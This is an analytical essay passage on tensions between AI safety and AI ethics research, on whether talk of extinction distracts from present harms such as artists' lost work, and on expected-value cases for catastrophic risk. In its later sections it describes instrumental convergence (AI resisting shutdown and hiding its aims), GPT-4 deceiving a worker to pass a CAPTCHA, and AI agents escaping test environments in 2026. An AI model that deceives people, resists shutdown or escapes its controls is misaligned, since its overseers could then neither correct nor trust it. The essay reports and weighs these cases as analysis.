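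The 51% therefore probably exaggerates how many researchers work in both fields. The 83.1% has the opposite problem, because it excludes all researchers who work in both. A better study would measure how much of each person's work belongs to each field, and count a collaboration between a mostly-safety author and a mostly-ethics author as a partial link.

Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields depends on very few people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results table gives this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 228 people, appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers.

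Most of this reliance on a few researchers has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of researchers still appeared on 86.4% of the co-authorship chains. Any research field has some people who write papers with many others, and many chains pass through them. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This is a better sign of separation, though the two communities are only moderately further apart than chance would make them.

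### What they study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and noted which risks and remedies each paper covered.

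Each community studied some subjects that the other almost never did. Ethics researchers studied software that manages workers, the collection of data without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. They also paid much more attention to AI's current effects on labour. Safety researchers studied AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. They almost never used participatory methods, in which the people affected help to shape the research. This partly supports the complaint that safety researchers overlook other people's experience.

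Ethics and safety researchers both worried about misleading tests, weak regulation and malicious use. Both also wanted to understand how models reach their decisions. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help people hold someone responsible when a system failed, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure.

The abstracts have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar. Their comparison could also understate the overlap because it leaves out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research. They excluded it because they found it unclear what the term covers. Roytburg and Miller also set aside some of the people between the two groups before measuring the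 distance between them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the communities deal with their differences:

- In radical confrontation, each tries to discredit the other. 
- In disengagement, researchers avoid the subject and get on with their own work. 
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or a committee but divide up the topics and never discuss how these fit together. 
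- In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and work together on problems they share.

They favour the last, though they accept that confrontation can be useful when compromise would weaken regulation. Much of the argument over the 2023 letters was confrontation, but it forced the Future of Life Institute to state its position on present harms publicly.

Cooperation between the two communities on training data could help artists directly. Ethics researchers ask where the data came from and whether anyone had a right to use it. Safety researchers study memorisation, meaning how much of its training data a model can reproduce. An illustrator who sues an AI company may need both kinds of research, one to show that her pictures were in the training data and the other to show that the model can reproduce them. The writers who sued Meta had evidence that their books were in the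 training data, but not that the model could reproduce them.

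## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

People in AI ethics who ask safety advocates to talk less about extinction usually say that such talk takes something away from people AI is harming now. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A *Nature* editorial had made a similar complaint that June. The editorial called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive", according to a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*.

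The distraction argument has four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk uses some of them up.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. Present harms deserve those resources more.

If all four are true, people should talk less about existential risk. The first two are hard to deny, but the third does not follow from them. Suppose a parliament has time for three AI bills a year and uses one of them to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models. There may then be no time for a bill on digital replicas. But if alarm about AI leads the government to make time for a fourth bill, the frontier bill does not displace the replica bill.

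Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that public attention tends to gather around one subject because people take cues from each other about what matters. That subject could be extinction, but it could also be AI in general, which would help artists too.

The fourth premise depends on the size of the risk. If extinction is as unlikely as many people in AI ethics believe, money spent preventing it is wasted even if none of it would have gone to artists. If extinction is as likely as many safety researchers believe, taking some money from other problems may be justified, because so many lives are at stake. Two people can therefore agree on where the money went and still disagree about whether spending it there was a distraction.

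Evidence is more useful for testing the third premise, which comes in four versions.

| What present harms supposedly lose | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about bias or lost jobs after hearing about extinction |
| Research funding | Donors or researchers move from present harms to catastrophic risk |
| Law-making | Bills on present harms stall because of bills on catastrophic risk |
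| Pressure on AI companies | Warnings help companies sell their products or avoid rules |

Critics often combine two claims. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, argues that talk of existential risk diverts policy attention and funding, and that it leads the public to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. Such talk could divert attention and funding without making the public more willing to accept present harms.

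### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

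In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential risk. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

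The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, so the last column uses their results corrected for this.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Clearly different from zero? |
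|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the second study's fall in the perceived impact of present harms supports the distraction argument. A fall of that size would lower a rating of 7 out of 10 to about 6.6. The third study, which had more participants, found a slight rise, and its margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.2 points. The earlier fall may have been due to chance or to a difference in method, since participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

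Even after reading about extinction, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is strong evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers forget about job losses.

The experiments provide much less evidence about budgets and laws, because participants could rate both extinction and job losses as serious risks without having to choose between them, as a foundation must when it divides a fixed budget. The experiments also controlled what participants read, so they couldn't measure whether editors drop stories about illustrators to run ones about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review,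 likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Outside the experiments, Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023. Several of the researchers also gained Twitter followers faster than before. They might have gained more if newspapers had been writing about bias, so these figures rule out a collapse of interest but not a smaller loss.

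Copyright, the subject closest to artists' complaints, may be an exception. Searches for it rose overall in 2023 but tended to be somewhat lower when searches about existential risk were unusually high, even after accounting for general interest in AI. This is weak evidence of distraction, because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and other news could have affected both kinds of search.

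The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also stopped believing that the two communities compete for influence over policy, because he had seen each benefit from the other's campaigns even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

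### Research funding

AI safety has much richer donors than AI ethics does. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to safety research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By comparison, the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to Gebru's institute, DAIR, was $1.1 million over two years.

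This gap does not show that AI safety took money from AI ethics. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, and if its donors had never heard of existential risk from AI, they might well have spent the money on malaria nets or pandemic prevention. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar point about research on robot rights and research on algorithmic bias. The two fields publish at comparable rates but differ substantially in funding and policy influence, and the paper says this difference does not show that one displaces the other.

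A better test is whether groups working on present harms lost support after extinction became a popular topic. Early evidence suggests they did not. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its yearly support for DAIR rose by about 65% between its 2021 and 2023 grants. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, without saying over what period.

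But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may reflect plans made before the 2023 letters. Ford is also one of the main funders of AI ethics, so it would probably be among the last to stop funding it. Ford's records also would not show an undecided donor who read about extinction and then chose a safety group over DAIR.

Diversion is more plausible with public money. Loi and colleagues mention Britain's Alignment Project, which uses money from governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on controlling future AI systems. A government that contributes to it could have paid for studies of freelancers' incomes instead. But it could also have spent the money on something unrelated, such as fusion research, so the diversion is possible but not proven.

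Researchers' time is limited too. Roytburg and Miller list talent among the resources that existential risk supposedly diverts, and a doctoral student who writes a thesis on deceptive AI can't also write one on voice cloning. Finding out how often this happens would require following students and researchers over several years to see whether those who entered safety would otherwise have worked on present harms. Grant totals don't include that information.

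A harm can also go unstudied for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected risks such as addiction and the loss of skills, suggests that companies prioritize problems that existing laws cover, that affect their profits or that are easy to identify. A freelancer's lost commissions usually meet none of these conditions, because no law forbids clients from switching to a generator, the AI company profits when they do, and even economists have trouble counting the losses.

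### What governments have taken up

In environmental policy, some people ask whether climate change has taken attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Yet the air in rich countries has become cleaner during the years when people there have worried most about the climate. It might have become cleaner still if they had worried less, so the comparison shows only that a distant danger and a present one can both get attention.

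American AI policy in 2023 followed a similar pattern. President Biden's executive order came in October, five months after the statement on extinction. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which was a loss for both communities.

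Britain's summit, held days after Biden's order, is better evidence of distraction. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international talks and national laws were better suited to present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, replied that the choice of topics determines "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Whether artists lost anything from the summit's focus depends on whether national governments then neglected them.

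To get a broader view of what governments write about, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model sort about 1,000 documents by the risks they cover. "Economic and cultural devaluation", the category closest to artists' losses, was among the five least covered. Arts, entertainment and recreation was among the three least covered sectors in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that helped with the pilot study.

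So governments seem to neglect creative work, but these results don't suggest that talk of extinction is the reason. The best-covered subjects included security flaws, weak governance, privacy and transparency, and at least the last two are long-standing concerns of AI ethics. The least-covered subjects included harm to artists, but also dangers from several AI systems interacting, which safety researchers study. The results are rough, since most of the documents are American federal proposals and the model tended to count risks as covered when the documents barely discussed them.

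### Did frontier models delay laws for artists?

Governments have not usually acted on frontier models while leaving artists to wait, which is the pattern that would be expected if safety campaigns had used up the time for law-making.

| Government | Training data and digital replicas | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No new rules on either; government withdrew its preferred plan on training in March 2026 | No legislative framework as of November 2026 |
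| US Congress | Replica bill passed a Senate committee in June 2026, then stalled | Proposals but no law on superintelligence |
| California | Replica and training-data laws signed in September 2024 | Safety bill vetoed in September 2024; narrower law signed a year later |
| European Union | Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |

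California is the clearest test because its legislature passed both kinds of bill in the same session. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on digital replicas and one that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Less than two weeks after signing the replica laws, he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The European Union put both sets of duties in one law, the AI Act, so it didn't have to pass one set before the other.

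The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give people a federal right over their own voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz then blocked it single-handedly in September, as part of a long quarrel with Senator Marsha Blackburn over how to regulate AI. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Tell Congress*, argues that the bill would create another layer of internet censorship.

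Limited Senate time does matter. One senator can stop a bill when its supporters try to pass it without a formal vote, and overcoming the objection can take days of debate that party leaders may prefer to spend on something else. But there is no sign that they were saving those days for a bill about extinction.

Britain's government has done little for either community. It first preferred to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and its consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. It had dropped that preference by the time it published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Parliament had required by law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government left all options open and planned a summer consultation on digital replicas.

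Meanwhile, the government put off a bill on AI. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) attributed the delay to American policy rather than to requests from artists. In October 2026, however, the government proposed a clause letting it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). It added the clause to an existing cybersecurity bill, which probably took less of Parliament's time than a separate bill would have.

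A British minister has used artists' rights as a reason not to regulate frontier AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work usually risks a lawsuit, not a criminal charge. British copyright is also little use against a model trained abroad, as Getty found in its case against Stability AI. Narayan's reasoning leaves safety advocates without a law and gives artists no new protection.

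There are also signs of the opposite problem, in which work on safety displaces work on present harms. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, such as the lack of a power to stop a dangerous release, but none is specifically about creative work. Although the committee had taken evidence on AI and the workforce in April, it devoted the first report of its inquiry to safety and security. Civil servants who spend the autumn answering that report have less time to draft rules on replicas. This kind of distraction is hard to rule out because it happens before there is a bill that could be delayed.

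Even if talk of extinction does distract from present harm, the distraction can explain only part of what artists lack, because laws on digital replicas and AI training would bring back few lost commissions. No widely supported bill would make magazines hire illustrators again, so illustrators might still lose work if Parliament devoted all its time to present harms.

### Do the warnings help AI companies?

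Some critics think AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it is good for business. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender describes the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from exploited labour and environmental damage. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, which from 1953 answered evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks.

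The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker than it looks, because cigarette makers cast doubt on the danger of their product, while AI companies say theirs could be even more dangerous than it seems. Tobacco companies would have risked a ban if their executives had warned that cigarettes might kill everyone.

Still, a warning can be good advertising. A marketing director who hears that a model may soon be smarter than people could easily conclude that it can write her brochures. But this benefit may have limits. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reports that bankers want AI companies to tone down the fear before selling shares to the public. The report is second-hand, but the request would make sense, because investors have to worry about lawsuits and bans as well as sales.

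Warnings could also help large companies shape regulation. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $5 million would have to close. The large company might welcome such a law even if it thought the danger was imaginary. However, a law can exempt small developers, as the bill SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill. Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

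That opposition counts heavily against the view that the warnings are simply a strategy for getting favourable rules, but it does not prove that the companies are sincere. A company might like talking about extinction in general, which requires nothing of it, and still fight any particular law that would make it liable for damage. This would be cynical but effective, and an artist has reason to be suspicious of executives who do both.

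AI companies also disagree with each other about the warnings. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used a version of the distraction argument, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was then giving away the weights of its Llama models, and rules based on catastrophic risk might have stopped it from doing so. A company can therefore gain from calling extinction a distraction, just as another gains from warning about it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who debate AI risk, found four speakers who argued that fear of doom crowds out attention to concrete harms. The same line of reasoning included the complaint that such fear leads to harmful regulation, so an illustrator who wants stricter rules has reason to be careful about accepting help from people who argue this way.

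Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains why people outside the labs see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of danger while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. It argues that many insiders mean what they say, because they work with more powerful models than the public has seen. To them, the danger is "a clear reality, not hype". But sincere warnings can also suit the insiders' employers, so knowing their motives would not settle whether the warnings do harm.

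It matters more to artists whether the companies that warn loudest about extinction have avoided paying them, and so far those companies have not. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement on extinction, agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Meta, whose leaders were more dismissive of the danger, won its fair-use ruling. These results depended on piracy and on the evidence each set of authors brought, not on what anyone had said about extinction. Artists have made many of their gains through courts and union negotiations, neither of which requires legislative time.

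### AlgorithmWatch's moderate version

AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful version of the argument. In its 2025 position paper, Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas, the sole or overriding concern. They think research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could inform each other, but not when people treat extinction as so much worse than anything else that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every present harm.

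This version of the argument is harder to refute with data on grants or headlines because it is mainly about how people set priorities. If a committee values any reduction in extinction risk above any number of artists' careers, artists will lose whenever the two conflict, however many bills the committee passes in other years. But the argument applies only to people who reason this way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and worries mainly about people alive today can support a safety law without believing that illustrators don't matter.

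Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. If everyone assumes it is coming, governments will ask how to control it without asking whether companies should build it. That is a fair criticism of some AI executives, but not of safety advocates who want to stop the development of superintelligence.

Their evidence of political influence is more concrete. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums in 2023. This shows that safety donors had access to an important office, but it does not show that present harms got less attention there. The forums included sessions on the workforce, copyright and "doomsday scenarios".

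Loi and colleagues are least convincing when they say that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten companies' current business. A six-month pause in training, or a government power to halt a release, would threaten that business more directly than many of the rules artists have asked for. A developer could still sell its generator after paying every illustrator for her pictures, but it couldn't sell a model whose release a regulator had halted.

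They are more persuasive when they argue that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. In their account, violations of human rights weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy can't coordinate to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals, though they accept that it needs more research. If they are right, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk, and a donor would not always have to choose between them.

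## The argument that catastrophic risk should come first

Even if talk of extinction takes little from artists, a donor with $1 million to give still has to choose between problems, and so does a graduate picking a career. Many people in AI safety would tell them to choose catastrophic risk. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, or everyone.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
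3. Work done now can lower that probability.
4. Few people do this work, so an extra person or dollar achieves a lot.

If all four are true, the next dollar probably does more good there than almost anywhere else.

### An example with numbers

The expected loss from a risk is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If $1 billion of safety research cut this risk by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, the expected gain would be 80,000 lives. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which would make the gain worth $800 billion.

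The same $1 billion could give $20,000 each to 50,000 illustrators who have lost clients. Those payments would be worth about $1 billion, or somewhat more, since money matters more to people who have little. Safety research is worth far more in this comparison, but both the 1% and the thousandth are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when they do.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
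|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 80 | $800 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | $800 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.08 | $800,000 |

Helping the illustrators is slightly better in the middle two rows and more than a thousand times better in the last row. Someone who believes in a 1% risk of extinction can therefore still prefer to help illustrators, if they think safety research achieves almost nothing. The research could even do harm, because companies may release more powerful AI systems sooner if it makes the systems easier to control.

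These figures count only people alive today. Also counting a trillion future people would multiply them all by about 126. The middle rows would then clearly favour safety research, but the last would still favour the illustrators. Concern for the far future therefore matters only in the cases between the extremes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering distant generations.

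*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses similar reasoning to find that an ideal government would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it were as low as 1%. The model discounts the future by 3% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for only about a twentieth of the same benefit today. But the calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk completely. It estimates the value of safety but not how much safety the money can buy, so it gives little support to the paper's further claim that society invests far too little in safety research.

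The fourth premise, that few people do this work, is true compared with AI development. Safety and ethics papers made up only about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller started with. But AI safety is not neglected compared with the losses of creative workers. One donor has given $336 million to alignment research, while economists studying illustrators have to rely on data from a handful of websites. If neglect is a reason to fund a subject, it is also a reason to fund studies of freelancers' incomes.

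### Probabilities without a track record

Forecasters usually base a probability on past cases or a well-tested theory, and extinction by AI has neither. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The estimates also vary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *Noema*, 2023) calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely".

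However, an unknown probability is not necessarily small. A government that refuses to name a figure and spends nothing on safety is acting as if the figure were tiny. The objection is a bigger problem for people who rely on a precise estimate than for those whose decision would be the same at 0.1% as at 10%.

Some people try to avoid the problem by treating extinction as infinitely bad. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that any chance of total and permanent destruction, however small, outweighs any possible gain, because gains are finite. But halting AI could also have some tiny chance of ending humanity, for instance if AI would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

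Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell would last forever. They suspect that most AI researchers don't really accept this reasoning, since few of them want to outlaw the chips that AI runs on. The comparison works only against the infinite version of the argument, because in the finite version in the table, a catastrophe that is unlikely enough doesn't come first.

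### Are the scenarios plausible?

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström bases the case for catastrophic risk on three claims: it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, people may do so fairly soon, and the machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its builders get its goals right.

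Two ideas support the third claim. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a smarter machine won't necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that very different goals require some of the same steps. A system is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so it may resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources. It may also hide its aims until it is too strong to stop. Häggström admits that nobody has proved this with mathematical rigor, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

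Richards and colleagues ask how such a system would kill everyone. Species have driven others extinct, they say, by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. They think none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and cables, and a superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and keep people alive. It could do without them only once mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves. Each major step towards that point would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

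They add that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid spread of plants is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species. But this example supports their opponents, because the extinction was a side effect of the plants' spread, and safety researchers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe in the same way, without any hostility toward people.

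AI's dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that it will wipe out humanity in the next few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI, because a system that needed human labour would have a reason to keep people alive and obedient. Häggström points out that an AI without robots could act through people by deceiving them. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve an image puzzle designed to keep out bots.

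The checkpoints help only if someone is willing to stop at them. A company that pauses before automating its factories may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't.

### What the events of 2026 changed

The *Noema* essay called the danger hypothetical, a description that was easier to defend in 2023. By late 2026, AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, and AI had solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. It is no longer speculative to say that AI can outdo specialists at difficult intellectual work, or that AI systems sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

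Much of the path to extinction is still speculative. No AI system is known to have pursued a secret goal for months, kept itself running without human help or killed people on a large scale. Skill at mathematics does not show that a system could defeat opponents who can cut off its power. A break-in by an AI agent is little evidence of its motive. An agent taking a shortcut to finish its task can do as much damage as one with a long-term aim of its own, but the second is more likely to resist correction.

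People eventually discovered the publicly known break-ins, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 100,000 in 2023 should probably put it higher now, but these events don't show how much higher.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will have its effects gradually and that people can control it by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

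They distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of products that use them. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital may need years to test a product, retrain its staff and settle who is liable when the product fails. This delay gives people time to notice and respond to dangers.

Creative work only partly fits this view. Job posts for freelance writing fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, because a client who needs a product description can switch to AI in an afternoon. Film studios have had to negotiate with unions before making the switch. Adoption seems to be faster where one buyer can decide alone than where a whole organisation has to change.

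Slow adoption also protects people better against some catastrophes than others. AI can't take over an army unless generals adopt it, but an agent may need only an internet connection to attack a power grid. The mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence against the normal-technology view, which is mainly about adoption. The break-ins are stronger evidence against it, because they didn't depend on the victims adopting anything.

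Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning defences that are useful however AI develops. Better security for power grids is one example, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% could support it too.

### Who gains power in an emergency

Even a real danger can be used as an excuse to concentrate control of AI. People who believe that one bad release could end humanity may let a few companies or agencies decide who can build it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, says that the risk of a sudden takeover calls for centralised control like that over nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few developers concentrates power and makes society more fragile. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on publishing models and training data could make it harder to promote transparency and prevent monopolies.

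Artists would have mixed feelings about such control. If the law allowed only three companies to train large models, photographers would have three possible buyers for a training licence, and each could offer very little. But photographers would know whom to sue, and a regulator could inspect three sets of training data much more easily than three hundred.

The objection is a reason against some ways of preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. It applies more to licensing schemes than to research. A scientist who publishes a way to detect deception in AI systems, for example, does not give anyone a monopoly.

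### Is a lost livelihood the smaller harm?

Extinction would be worse than job losses because it would kill everyone, including illustrators. But it is uncertain, while some illustrators have already lost their clients.

An illustrator who earned $20,000 a year would lose $200,000 if her income fell by half for the next 20 years. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of being killed by AI is equivalent to a loss of $100,000, so for her the lost income is twice as large a harm. For society as a whole, the catastrophic risk is larger. If 100,000 people suffered the same loss, the total would be $20 billion, while a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives comes to $800 trillion.

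The two calculations give different answers because everyone bears the risk of extinction, while a small group bears the loss of work. That group also gets few of the benefits. Many go to AI companies and to clients who now pay less for pictures, an unfairness that doesn't show in the totals.

Lost income is also easier to compensate for than death, but few displaced artists have received any compensation. The Anthropic settlement pays authors for piracy, and a client who switches to a generator owes its former illustrator nothing. Money may not fully make up for the loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* describes ruin as a point from which there is no recovery. The paper is mainly about the destruction of whole systems, but one person's career can also end for good. A novelist who gives up at fifty may never return to writing, even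 though other people go on publishing novels.

The expected-loss argument is about where spare money does the most good, and it doesn't cancel debts. A driver who dents a parked car has to pay for the repair, even if the money would do more good preventing pandemics. Similarly, if a developer wronged a photographer by copying her pictures, a large safety budget doesn't excuse it.

### Small harms that add up

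All these comparisons treat present harm and catastrophic risk as separate, but Kasirzadeh argues that present harms can lead to catastrophe. She calls an existential risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She calls it accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

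She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised replacements have appeared, partly because AI handles even creative development. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the necessary taxes. Surveillance and deepfakes have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments facing crises at home fail to cooperate as regional conflicts grow into wars.

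Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, so the 40% is not a forecast. The scenario links artists' losses to extinction only if the earlier damage makes the final collapse much more likely. Suppose such an attack has a 10% chance of happening, and would cause a collapse one time in ten in a weakened society but one time in a hundred in a healthy one. Keeping society healthy would then cut the risk of collapse from 1% to 0.1%. If the attack would cause a collapse one time in eleven even in a healthy society, keeping it healthy would barely reduce that risk.

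Historians might object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent.

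In Kasirzadeh's account, and in the one by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback always makes matters worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these authors underestimate how people fight back, and mentions the strikes in creative industries as an early example. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers displaced by earlier machines.

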